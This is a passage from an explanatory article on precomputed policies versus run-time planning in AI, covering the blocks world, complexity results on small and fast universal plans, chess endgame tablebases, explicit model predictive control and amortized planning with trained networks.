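# Precomputed reactions, planning at run time, and learned policies as amortized plans

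## Stored responses and planning on the spot

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out where actions would lead before taking them. An agent, such as a robot or a game program, can plan in advance and store its responses, so that it only has to find the right one when it acts, or it can wait until a situation arises and plan then. Researchers have argued over this choice since the 1980s, because storing a response for every situation may need more memory than anyone could build, and planning on the spot may take longer than the situation allows.

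### The blocks world

The usual small example is the blocks world, in which a robot stacks labelled cubes into towers on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World* that it has little practical significance, but no other example has appeared so often in the planning literature since the 1960s. Gupta and Nau (1992) give the standard rules in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. Every block stands on the table or on one other block, and no block carries more than one block directly. A block with nothing on it is clear. The only action is moving one clear block, either to the table, which has room for all of them, or onto another clear block.

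A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. Here, that means what each block stands on. A *goal* is a condition that some states meet, such as "A is on B and B is on C". A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one that meets the goal. A *planner* is a program that takes a state, a goal and a model of the actions (what each one requires and changes) and searches for a plan.

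A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, however it is expressed or computed. A printed table or a page of if-then rules can be a policy. A *universal plan* is a policy worked out in advance that prescribes an immediately executable action for every possible state. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, requires the actions to be immediately executable because a table could otherwise hold the entry "think about your situation and decide what to do", which would be ordinary planning under another name.

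In terms borrowed from computer programming, *compile time* is the period before the agent acts, when it or its designers can prepare responses, and *run time* is the period in which it must act. *Deliberation* is computation at run time that compares possible courses of action before the agent chooses one.

### One decision, made two ways

In a problem that planning researchers call Sussman's anomaly, block C stands on block A, blocks A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The obvious method, achieving the two halves of the goal one after the other, fails in either order. If the planner puts B on C first, A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three. If it clears A and puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

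Three blocks allow only thirteen states, so a universal plan for this goal fits on half a page:

| State | Stored action | Moves left |
|---|---|---|
| A on B on C | stop | 0 |
| B on C, A apart | A onto B | 1 |
| all three on the table | B onto C | 2 |
| B on A, C apart | B onto C | 2 |
| C on A, B apart | C to the table | 3 |
| C on B, A apart | C to the table | 3 |
| A on B, C apart | A to the table | 3 |
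| A on C, B apart | A to the table | 3 |
| C on B on A | C to the table | 3 |
| B on C on A | B to the table | 4 |
| A on C on B | A to the table | 4 |
| C on A on B | C to the table | 4 |
| B on A on C | B to the table | 4 |

A robot with this table looks at the blocks, finds the fifth row and moves C to the table. Then it looks again and finds the third row. If somebody knocks a tower over in the meantime, the robot finds a different row, whose action is as good as any other row's.

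A robot without the lookup table has to search. From the starting state it has three possible moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. There are ten possible sequences of two moves and thirty-one of three, and exactly one of the thirty-one reaches the goal. A planner does less work if it remembers the states it has already reached and drops any sequence that returns to one. It finds three new states after one move, five more after two, and the last four after three. By then it has seen all thirteen states, so in this tiny world the search covers as many states as the lookup table, but it does so at run time.

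This method, which tries every shorter sequence before any longer one, is called breadth-first search. Nau notes in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* that the memory it needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution, which is why practical planners more often follow one promising sequence at a time.

A planner can also serve as a policy. The robot runs it in the current state, carries out only the first action of the plan, observes the result and runs it again. This can fail even when every plan is correct. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) describes a world with two facts, p and q, where the goal is to make p true and one action is enough. Its imaginary planner returns "switch q off, then make p true" when q holds, and "switch q on, then make p true" when q does not hold. A robot that replans after the first step of each plan will switch q on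 and off forever. This cannot happen if the planner always returns a shortest plan, because every step leaves one fewer to go.

### Three costs

The two robots pay for the same decision in different ways, and three costs need separate accounts:

- computation in advance: the work done at compile time;
- size: the memory that the stored responses, or the planner itself, take up;
- time per decision: the work done at run time before each action.

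The table requires solving the problem from every state in advance and storing every answer, but each decision is then quick. The planner needs no such preparation and takes up little room, but it may be slow every time. Jonsson and Backstrom prove that both extremes exist for every planning problem of a standard kind, in which a list of true-or-false facts describes each state. The table can be a tree of questions, where the robot reaches its answer after at most one question per fact, but the tree has exponential size. Their planner stays the same size however large the problem becomes and uses a modest amount of memory, but its running time has no comparable limit.

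Polynomial growth is growth like a fixed power of the problem size n, such as n³. Exponential growth is growth like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n increases by 1. The difference is hard to see when n is small.

| n | n³ | 2ⁿ | States of a world with n blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 125 | 32 | 501 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 58,941,091 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ |

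The last column comes from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of "sets of lists"*. A tower is an ordered list of blocks, so the number of ways to divide n labelled items into lists is also the number of ways to stack n labelled blocks. These numbers grow even faster than 2ⁿ. At one byte per entry, a table for ten blocks takes 59 megabytes, which fits on any phone. A table for twenty blocks would fill some 330 million one-terabyte drives and cover only one goal. Exponential growth is also a problem for computing time. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would take about thirteen days to perform 2⁵⁰ steps and roughly 40 trillion years to perform 2¹⁰⁰.

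Size also depends on how someone writes the policy down. The thirteen rows above shrink to four rules, which the robot reads from the top, obeying the first that applies:

1. If A is on B and B is on C, stop.
2. If B is on C, C is on the table, and A and B are clear, move A onto B.
3. If B and C are clear and C is on the table, move B onto C.
4. Otherwise, take the clear block that stands on another block and put it on the table.

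Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs*, built robot control programs from ordered lists of this kind. The four rules give the same action as the table in every state, so they are the same policy in a much smaller form. Much of the dispute described below is about how often a policy can be shortened this way.

The time a planner needs depends just as much on what kind of plan someone asks for. Finding *some* plan in the blocks world is easy, because the planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux (1996) describe programs that found nearly shortest plans for ten thousand blocks in a second on the computers of the time. But Gupta and Nau prove that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every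 case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Slaney and Thiébaux report that their program for shortest plans handles up to about 150 blocks.

On this evidence, planning at run time is clearly better, since a complete table is already infeasible at twenty blocks. But the basic blocks world is easy for planners. Gupta and Nau also consider a version with blocks of different sizes and a table that holds only a limited number of them. In that version, the shortest plan for some problems is exponentially long, so even a planner that found each step immediately would need exponential time to write the plan out.

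### Where the question arose

These drawbacks began to matter in practice with the mobile robots of the 1980s. A classical planner assumed one known starting state and produced one sequence of actions, so a robot that followed the sequence without checking its surroundings could easily go wrong once something moved. Kaelbling (1987) argued in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that any intelligent system in a moderately complex or unpredictable environment must be reactive, by which she meant that it responds to changes as they happen. A robot that carries out a plan without checking whether its actions had their intended effects is not reactive in this sense.

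Schoppers (1987) wrote in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that engineers at the time got reactive behavior only by programming the reactions by hand. He proposed generating them automatically and introduced the term "universal plan". His planner received a goal and a description of the available actions but no particular starting state, so it could not commit to one course of events. It had to specify a reaction for each situation that might arise, and events at run time determined which part of the plan the robot used. He illustrated this with a blocks world in which a baby occasionally knocked down the towers.

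An agent is reactive if it chooses its actions at run time from the present situation, without comparing possible futures, regardless of where its stored reactions came from. Schoppers's robot did no planning while it acted because a planner had computed its reactions beforehand. An observer who watched only the robot could not tell these reactions from ones a programmer had written.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked on a related design that connected a robot's sensors to its actions through a circuit of simple logic gates. Ginsberg, who reports their work, thought it differed from Schoppers's in one important way. Its perception component could perform any computation on the sensor readings before passing them on. In principle, this component could do the planning itself and send the circuit a signal that amounted to "take action 1 now". The circuit could then be tiny, but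 only because another part of the robot did the planning.

Ginsberg objected to the size of universal plans. He set aside the work of computing the responses in advance and compared the number of possible universal plans with the much smaller number that small circuits can express. From this he argued that the stored plan must in general grow exponentially with the number of sensors, so an agent has to think before it acts rather than only look up a stored response. In one of his examples, a robot must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". He put the number of situations at more than 9!, or 362,880, which counts only the single towers of nine. Including all the other arrangements brings the total to 4,596,553.

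Ginsberg also used the baby example to argue against its inventor. Suppose the baby moves the first block every time the robot goes to fetch the second. A person would soon stop putting it back and try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The right action can depend on many details, such as where the baby is and even whose baby it is, so Ginsberg saw little reason to expect a short list of rules to capture it.

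Schoppers replied in the same issue. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), he described universal plans as stored reactions for whole classes of situations, which save time but use more memory, "the classic time-space trade-off". He called both extremes undesirable and defended only some increase in memory use. Ginsberg had no objection to planning ahead for every reasonably likely contingency, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". The two were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, but they still disagreed about whether the problems robots actually meet are regular enough for a complete plan to stay small. Seven years later, Jonsson and Backstrom admired the ingenuity on both sides but judged that neither had settled the question with formal rigor.

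Engineers can now also store responses in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs are good. In a neural network policy, the input describes the state and the output selects an action. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*, and because the number of layers is fixed, an easy state and a hard one get the same amount of computation. A language-model agent uses a network trained to continue text. A surrounding program gives the network a written description of the goal and the situation, then carries out the actions it writes. The network may also write out some reasoning first, which adds forward passes and so takes more time. For both kinds of network, training is the computation done in advance, the weights are what is stored, and the forward passes determine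 the time per decision. When the training examples come from a planner, most of the planning computation happens before run time and is shared across many later decisions. This is called amortized planning. The network has no separate row for each state, but it gives some output for every state it receives, including those nobody planned for.

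## Why a complete set of responses must be large or slow

Ginsberg's arithmetic comparing universal plans with small circuits is sound, but it concerns policies in general, and a robot needs only useful ones. Jonsson and Backstrom later proved a result about particular planning problems, but their result depends on an unproven, though widely believed, assumption.

### Counting policies and circuits

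The robot in Ginsberg's argument has n sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. He assumes that the sensors are independent, so all 2ⁿ combinations of readings can occur, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. The robot also has actuators, such as motors, that are either on or off. In the simplest case it has one, and the policy specifies whether the robot acts or stays still for each combination of readings.

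Such a policy is a list of 2ⁿ yes-or-no answers, and any list of that length is a policy. Two sensors give four situations and 2⁴ = 16 policies. Five sensors give 32 situations and more than four billion policies. In general, n sensors give 2 to the power 2ⁿ policies.

Ginsberg writes a policy down as a circuit of logic gates with two inputs and one output each. An output can depend on two inputs in 16 ways, so there are 16 types of gate. A full description of a circuit with g gates gives the type of every gate and the starting point of every wire. There are two wires into each gate and one into the actuator, 2g + 1 in all, and each can start at any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

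16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1).

If every policy is to have a circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as policies. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into

4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) ≥ 2ⁿ.

The smallest g that satisfies the inequality grows as follows:

| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 20 million |
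| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

Ginsberg says that n sensors require "on the order of 2ⁿ" gates, which is somewhat too high. The number is closer to 2ⁿ/(2n), but it still almost doubles with each additional sensor.

The table gives the number of gates at which circuits could cover every policy, but nearly all individual policies need almost that many. With 20 sensors, circuits just thirty gates short of the requirement can express fewer than one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Ginsberg argued that approximating the ideal policy with coarser actions, such as moving a robot 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, does not help, because even the coarsest choice, whether or not to act, leads to exponential growth. Tolerating mistakes does not help much either, since allowing the circuit to be wrong in 1 percent of situations only lowers the requirement for 20 sensors to about 28,700 gates.

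### The objection from structure

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this argument is not specific to acting, since circuits for an arbitrary function grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because an image has too many pixels. Vision is possible because the functions it requires are far from arbitrary. Many combinations of inputs never occur, and a system can sort the others into categories with little computation.

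Ginsberg's assumption of independent sensors fails badly in the blocks world, where most conceivable inputs never occur. A robot that watches nine blocks through one sensor for each fact of the form "x is on y" or "x is on the table" needs 81 sensors, which have 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, conceivable readings. Only 4,596,553 of these are possible because, for example, a block cannot be in two places or above itself.

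To show what a system can do with such regularities, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program for the fruitcake problem. Its control circuit has 152 gates and copies any stack of lettered blocks on the right-hand side of the scene. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, for which he counts 45!, or roughly 10⁵⁶, configurations. The circuit gets its input from a simulated visual system with a handful of markers that point at places in the image. The circuit can move a marker up or down by one block, make it jump to the next object, or drop it on a block with a given letter. The visual system reports whether a marker is over a block, the table or empty space, and whether two markers are in the same place.

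To copy the next letter, Blockhead reads it from the model stack and places a second marker on a loose block with the same letter. It then moves a third marker from that block to the top of anything piled on it. If the second and third markers are on the same block, that block is clear and Blockhead adds it to the copy. Otherwise, Blockhead puts the top block on the table and checks again. Blockhead never represents the whole arrangement, because the identity of the blocks in the pile doesn't matter.

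The 152 gates are only part of Blockhead, which also relies on a visual system to find letters and moves its markers many times for each block it moves. The markers serve as a memory, so Blockhead can react differently to the same sensor readings, which a policy in Ginsberg's sense cannot do. Ginsberg had already complained about a fruitcake solution by Nilsson, whose special sensors reported how much of the word was standing and which block the robot should move to free another. This complaint applies less to Blockhead because its visual operations, except for letter reading, would be useful for many other tasks.

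A huge number of situations does not by itself make a policy large. But Chapman called both the fruitcake problem and Blockhead, the program that solves it, trivial, and the problem is also easy for a planner. Blockhead is therefore little evidence that harder problems have equally convenient structure. Ginsberg's harder case was chess, where shifting a piece by one square can completely change the best move.

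Ginsberg also noticed that his count applies to planners, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. A small planner cannot produce every possible policy any more than a small circuit can. He still believed in planning because of "an intuitive sense" that one can solve problems by figuring out what to do, though he granted that this works only in a predictable environment. Both sides therefore relied on structure, and counting alone gives no reason to prefer one design to the other.

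A short planning program differs from a small circuit mainly in speed, since the program may run for a long time before it answers, while the circuit answers quickly. The policies that matter in planning have short definitions, because a goal and a list of actions determine which responses are correct. The question is whether every such definition has a policy that is both small and fast.

### Giving up one requirement

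Jonsson and Backstrom call a policy *sound* if it prescribes only actions that are possible in the current state and reports success exactly when the goal holds. They call it *acceptance-complete*, or complete, if an agent that keeps following it reaches the goal from every state where this is possible, though not necessarily by a short route. A policy is *fast* if the time for one decision grows polynomially with the size of the world's description, and *small* if the program, its stored data and its working memory all grow polynomially too. They set no limit on the time spent preparing the policy.

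Either requirement is easy to meet without the other, as the tree of questions and the planner for shortest plans described earlier show.

Such a planner needs only a little memory, though this is less obvious. A world with n facts has 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan may pass through a large share of them, so the planner cannot always store the whole plan. It can instead use a method that Walter Savitch published in 1970. To find out whether one state can lead to another within 2ᵏ moves, the planner tries every state as a possible halfway point. It checks each half by the same method, one after the other, reusing the same memory. There are at most n levels of halving, and the planner stores only a few states at each level. For 20 facts, this takes perhaps a thousand bits of memory, but the number of checks can reach about 2⁴²⁰.

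Some problems have a complete policy that is both small and fast. If a polynomial-time method finds shortest plans, running it again in each state gives such a policy. Jonsson and Backstrom left open whether one always exists when *some* plan is easy to find but a shortest one is not.

### A world with no small and fast policy

Jonsson and Backstrom's main theorem is that some families of planning problems have no complete policy that is both small and fast, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They prove this by turning 3SAT, a well-known logic problem, into a planning problem.

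A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". The task is to set every variable to true or false so that at least one condition in each clause holds. A proposed solution is quick to check, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings, and no known method solves every puzzle in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. 3SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for 3SAT would yield one for every problem in the class.

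For each number of variables n, the proof uses a single planning world. Each variable gives two conditions, true and false, so there are 2n conditions and at most (2n)³ = 8n³ different clauses. The world has one fact for every possible clause, meaning "ticked off", and two facts for every variable, meaning "set to true" and "set to false". The agent can do the following:

- set a variable to true or to false, if it has no setting yet;
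- tick off a clause, if one of its three conditions holds under the settings made so far.

The goal is to tick off every clause. Clauses that are not in the puzzle start out ticked, so all puzzles with n variables share the same actions and goal and differ only in the starting state. The agent can reach the goal exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Take three variables and these four clauses:

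- p or q or r
- p or q or not r
- p or not q or r
- p or not q or not r

With three variables there are 216 possible clauses, and the agent starts with 212 of them ticked, all but the four in the puzzle. It can reach the goal in five actions by setting p to true and then ticking those four clauses. If it sets p to false instead, it can never reach the goal, because no setting of q and r satisfies all four clauses when p is false, and no action undoes a setting. A complete policy has to avoid every mistake of this kind in every solvable puzzle.

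Each action makes one new fact true and none makes a fact false, so no plan has more than 8n³ + 2n actions. Suppose there were a small, fast, complete policy for this world. We could write any 3SAT puzzle with n variables as a starting state and simulate the policy until it reported success or failure, which would take a polynomial number of quick decisions. The puzzle would have a solution exactly when the simulation ended in success, so the policy would solve every such puzzle in polynomial time.

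This still would not be a fast general method for 3SAT, because every n needs its own policy and preparing that policy could have taken any length of time. Complexity theorists call such help *advice*, meaning extra information that depends on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The class P/poly contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. The advice can even be something that no computer could produce. For example, the advice for length n could be one bit recording whether the nth computer program ever halts, which no program can determine in general. P/poly is therefore a generous model of compile time, because it allows unlimited preparation and limits only storage and the time to act.

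Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave evidence in the early 1980s that P/poly does not contain all of NP. Their theorem concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of problem classes that build on NP by combining "there is" with "for every". In 3SAT, the question is whether *there is* a setting that works. One level higher, it might be whether there is an opening move that works *for every* reply, and each further level adds another turn to the game. Karp and Lipton proved that if P/poly contained NP, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, so any game with a fixed number of turns could be expressed as a game with two.

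The proof works by changing the order of the turns. If small circuits could find z, one could replace the question "for every y, is there a matching z?" with "is there a small circuit that finds a matching z for every y?", which starts with "there is" instead of "for every". Repeating this exchange shortens longer series of turns. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, but nobody has proved it.

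If they are right, the theorem is hard to get around. Jonsson and Backstrom point out that it applies to any mechanism of polynomial size that answers in polynomial time, including the variables with which Schoppers later tried to shorten universal plans. Adding a small memory, as Blockhead does, doesn't affect the proof, because a simulation can carry the memory from one decision to the next.

The theorem also partly answers the objection from structure, because the 3SAT worlds are very regular. No action has more than two preconditions, no action makes a fact false, and all shortest plans have polynomial length. Evidently, a problem can have a short description and short plans without having a small, fast policy that covers all its starting states.

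In another respect, the theorem is weaker than Ginsberg's count. His argument needs no unproven assumption and gives an actual number of gates, although it does not identify a single policy that needs that many. Jonsson and Backstrom identify a specific family of problems but rule out only polynomial growth, so the size could still be far below 2ⁿ.

### Table, rule and shortest plan in the blocks world

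In the blocks world, whether a small and fast policy exists depends on how many unnecessary moves the robot may make. A complete table works for only one goal, but a two-line rule works for every fully specified goal and any number of blocks. A block is *in place* if it and every block beneath it are where the goal requires.

1. If a block that is not in place stands on another block, take the top block of its tower and put it on the table.
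2. Otherwise, find a block whose required support is clear and in place, and move it onto that support.

The robot stops when every block is in place. Anything on top of a misplaced block is also misplaced, so the first line never undoes finished work. The robot moves each misplaced block at most twice, once to the table and once to its final position. Any plan must move each of these blocks at least once, because the block or something beneath it is in the wrong position. The rule therefore never takes more than twice the fewest possible moves. Slaney and Thiébaux showed that methods of this kind run in time proportional to the number of blocks, and in their experiments the average number of moves was well below twice the minimum.

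The rule can come close to that limit. Suppose the block E stands alone and the other eight form a tower that reads K, A, C, T, I, U, R, F from top to bottom. The best plan moves them one after another onto E, which takes eight moves and spells "fruitcake" from the top down. The rule first puts seven of them on the table and then builds the tower, which takes fifteen moves. The robot could avoid the seven extra moves by checking whether a block can go straight to its final position.

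Other cases are harder. If A stands on B, C stands on D, and the goal is to exchange A and C, one of them must first be moved to the table. When many such blockages overlap, putting one block aside may release several others, and it is hard to choose the smallest set of blocks to put aside. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) proves that finding a shortest plan remains NP-hard even when the goal specifies the position of every block.

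| Method | What the robot stores | Work per decision | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table, nine blocks | 4,596,553 rows for each goal | one look-up | fewest |
| Complete table, twenty blocks | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ rows for each goal | one look-up | fewest |
| Unstack, then build | two lines for all goals | one pass over the blocks | at most twice the fewest |
| Planner for shortest plans | one program | exponential in the worst case with known methods | fewest |

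NP-hardness concerns the work of finding a plan, and leaves open whether an engineer with unlimited time could prepare a compact policy that always takes the shortest route. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) shows that for some blocks-world goals no small and fast policy always produces a shortest plan, unless P/poly contains NP. A two-line policy is enough if the robot may use up to twice the minimum number of moves, but a policy that always uses the minimum almost certainly cannot be both small and fast. In the 3SAT worlds, no complete policy is both small and fast, even if its plans may be wasteful.

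### Random effects and near-optimal policies

So far, the effect of every action has been predictable. In a *Markov decision process*, actions have random effects and states carry rewards, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. The description of such a process can also be far shorter than a list of its states. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions that each toss one coin. One sentence describes the process, but a complete table of its transition probabilities would have more than ten million entries.

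Liberatore asked whether every process with a short description has an optimal policy with a short description. Earlier proofs that optimal policies are hard to find did not answer this, because a hard problem can have a short solution. For example, no program can solve the halting problem in general, but the answer in each case is either yes or no.

He answered with a process that works like a betting game. The agent repeats one action, which adds random conditions to a list, until the list forms a complete 3SAT puzzle. The agent then bets on whether the puzzle has a solution, and the process picks a random setting for each of the n variables. A bet on "no" always pays 2. A bet on "yes" pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random setting solves the puzzle and 1 otherwise. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the expected payment for "yes" is just under 3, and further solutions raise it. An optimal agent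 therefore bets "yes" exactly when a solution exists. If a data structure of polynomial size always let the agent compute its best action in polynomial time, P/poly would again contain NP. This remains true even if the agent can use its whole history.

The proof depends heavily on the requirement that the agent be optimal. The random puzzles in this game have so many clauses that hardly any have a solution. With three variables there are 216 clauses, and the chance that a random setting of the variables satisfies all of them is about 3 in 10 trillion. An agent that always bets "no" therefore needs only one line of instructions and loses less than a hundred-billionth of the optimal reward.

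For other processes, even accepting a modest fraction of the possible reward does not allow a succinct policy. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) constructed a family of processes with short descriptions whose optimal policies have no succinct form in any standard parametric representation, meaning a formula with adjustable numbers. The result also covers policies that are only a "polynomially poor approximation" to the best achievable value. They describe the difficulty of planning in these processes as representational rather than just computational, so more computing time during preparation would not remove it. Neural networks are parametric representations too, but what the result implies for trained networks is a separate question.

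### What the theorems leave open

All these results concern families of problems that include hard cases, and many families may not include any. Bylander (1994) mentions one family for which Bäckström and Klein found planning to be tractable. In that family, each action changes a single variable, no two actions have the same effect, and no two actions require different values of a variable that they leave unchanged. The 3SAT worlds break the second condition, because up to three actions can mark the same clause as satisfied. Bylander regards problems of this sort as very specialized. The blocks world has small and fast policies but does not fit the description, since, for example, a block can reach the table from many positions. No known general test separates the problems with small, fast policies from the rest.

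Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, treat a policy as a compressed collection of plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal, so how far the collection can shrink depends on what the plans have in common. They compare policies with macros, which are named sequences of actions that can contain other macros. If the first of forty macros performs an action twice and each later one performs the previous macro twice, the last describes a plan of about a trillion actions. But macros and policies exploit different regularities, and Bäckström and his colleagues prove that neither can always replace the other. In the 3SAT worlds, for example, every individual plan is short enough to write out in full, but the whole collection has no small and fast policy if the usual conjecture holds.

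Completeness is also a very strict requirement. A policy that fails from one solvable state in a million is incomplete, and Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem does not rule out small, fast policies that fail so rarely. They mention GSAT, a randomized program that performed well in tests on 3SAT logic puzzles, even though no known method is fast in every case. Ginsberg found approximate universal plans entirely reasonable for tasks such as playing a video game, but objected to them where an agent ought to be able to improve its decisions by thinking longer.

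Whether rare failures are acceptable depends on which states the agent meets and how much harm a failure does. A blocks-world robot can undo a poor move, but in a 3SAT world one wrong variable setting is permanent and may make the goal unreachable.

Reversibility also makes randomized policies possible. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström consider worlds where every action can be undone by a single other action, as in the blocks world. Their policy chooses at random among the states it can reach in one move, and stops when it finds the goal. It stores almost nothing and decides quickly. Since there are no dead ends, it eventually finds the goal if the goal is reachable. The expected number of moves is then at most the number of states times the number of connections between them. If the agent hasn't found the goal after a hundred times this bound, it can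 report that no plan exists, with at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

The random walk may need many actions to reach the goal. The three-block world has 13 states and 15 connections, so the expected number of moves is at most 195, although no state is more than four moves from the goal in the earlier table. For nine blocks the limit exceeds 20 trillion. The walk may well arrive much sooner than these limits suggest, but Jonsson and colleagues also describe reversible worlds in which even the shortest plan is exponentially long. Their policy is small and makes each decision quickly, but it may have to make exponentially many decisions. They tested a randomized planner against Graphplan, an established deterministic planner. Neither was consistently faster, and no single feature of a problem reliably predicted how well the randomized planner would do.

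## From exact tables to networks trained on a planner's answers

Some chess endgames are small enough that programmers have built complete tables of them. An endgame *tablebase* covers every legal position with a given number of pieces, kings included, and gives the result with perfect play. The program that builds it works backwards from the end of the game, starting by marking all checkmates as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a won position. It repeats this step until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. To play from a tablebase, a program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result.

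Many chess programs use Syzygy, a set of endgame tables that Ronald de Man designed. For each position they cover, the tables give the result and the distance to the next capture or pawn move.

| Pieces | Legal positions | Size of the Syzygy files |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 26 billion | about 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | about 3.8 trillion | about 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | about 424 trillion | about 17 terabytes |

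Compression reduces the files to about a third of a bit per position, but each additional piece still makes them more than a hundred times larger. At that rate, the files for eight pieces would take about two petabytes, while a full game starts with thirty-two pieces. However, longer plans need no extra computation per move. The longest forced checkmate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, and a program with a suitable table finds each move with a few look-ups.

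### Storing a control law as a list of regions

Unlike chess positions, speeds, distances and temperatures vary continuously, so a table can only cover them on a grid of rounded values. Engineers built a table of this kind for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Some control problems have an exact alternative to such a grid.

In *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller uses a model to find the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost over the next N steps, within limits such as the maximum power of a motor. It applies only the first input, measures the result and plans again. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the possible states divide into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region one linear formula gives the best first input. *Explicit* MPC computes the regions and formulas in advance. At run time, the controller finds the region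 that contains the current state and applies that region's formula. In *Amortized Feedback Planning*, Huh (2026) credits a 2002 paper by Bemporad and colleagues with moving the optimization offline.

Suppose the state is a number x, the input u must lie between −1 and 1, and the next state is x + u. The controller looks one step ahead and minimizes (x + u)² + u². Without the limit, the best input is u = −x/2. The limit matters only when x is below −2 or above 2, so the complete control law has three regions:

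- if x is below −2, u = 1;
- if x is between −2 and 2, u = −x/2;
- if x is above 2, u = −1.

These three lines cover infinitely many states without any error. Over a horizon of N steps, each planned input can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which gives up to 3ᴺ combinations. That is 59,049 for ten steps and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Many combinations never occur, so real lists are shorter, but they can still grow quickly with the horizon and the number of inputs. Explicit MPC is therefore mainly suited to small systems that need very fast decisions.

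### What amortized planning is

To amortize a cost is to spread it over the time in which something is in use. Amortized planning spreads the cost of planning over a network's later decisions, in four steps:

1. Collect a sample of states, preferably similar to those the agent will meet.
2. Run the planner on each state and record its answer, which may be the best action or a value for every action.
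3. Adjust the network's weights until its outputs are close to the recorded answers.
4. At run time, give the network the current state and carry out the action that its output favors.

For a twenty-block world, for instance, a designer could generate a million random arrangements and goals, record the first move of a good plan for each, and train a network to predict that move. The sample would cover almost none of the 3.3 × 10²⁰ states, so the network's usefulness would depend on how well it chose moves in the rest.

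Unlike a lookup table, a network can give a wrong answer even for a state it was trained on. A cache of past plans, unlike either, grows while the agent works. When a new situation resembles an old one, the agent retrieves the old plan and may adapt it. It can't do this with a trained network, which doesn't store separate plans.

The same training method can be used to imitate human actions instead of a planner's answers. The chess project Maia trained a network on 12 million human games to predict which moves people of different strengths would play, mistakes included. In reinforcement learning without a planner, the agent has no examples to imitate. It tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The game program AlphaZero combines reinforcement learning with training on a planner's answers. It learns by playing against itself, but trains its network on the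 results of a tree search. This is amortized planning with a planner that improves along with the network.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let C be the advance cost, meaning the time for running the planner on the sample and training the network. Let p be the planner's time per decision and f the network's. Amortization has paid for itself after

N = C / (p − f)

decisions. If the network is no faster than the planner, it never does. The formula also gives a useful minimum. A designer who labels a million states, and lets the planner think as long about each as it would at run time, spends at least a million times p in advance. The network must then make more than a million decisions before it saves anything, however fast it is. And the formula assumes that the two make equally good decisions, which is often untrue.

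### The ChessBench experiment

The founding example for large modern networks comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how closely transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could approximate Stockfish 16 without searching at run time. Stockfish 16 was then the strongest chess engine.

For the first step, they took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million boards. For the second, they let Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move on every board. This produced 15.3 billion values and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single processor. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, c, which they converted into a percentage chance of winning:

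100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59 percent, and one of five pawns becomes 86 percent. The network learns to predict which of 128 equal intervals between 0 and 100 contains the percentage for a given board and move. The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters (weights), and its training went through the whole collection almost three times.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty forward passes in all, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. It doesn't look at replies or later positions, so it does not search.

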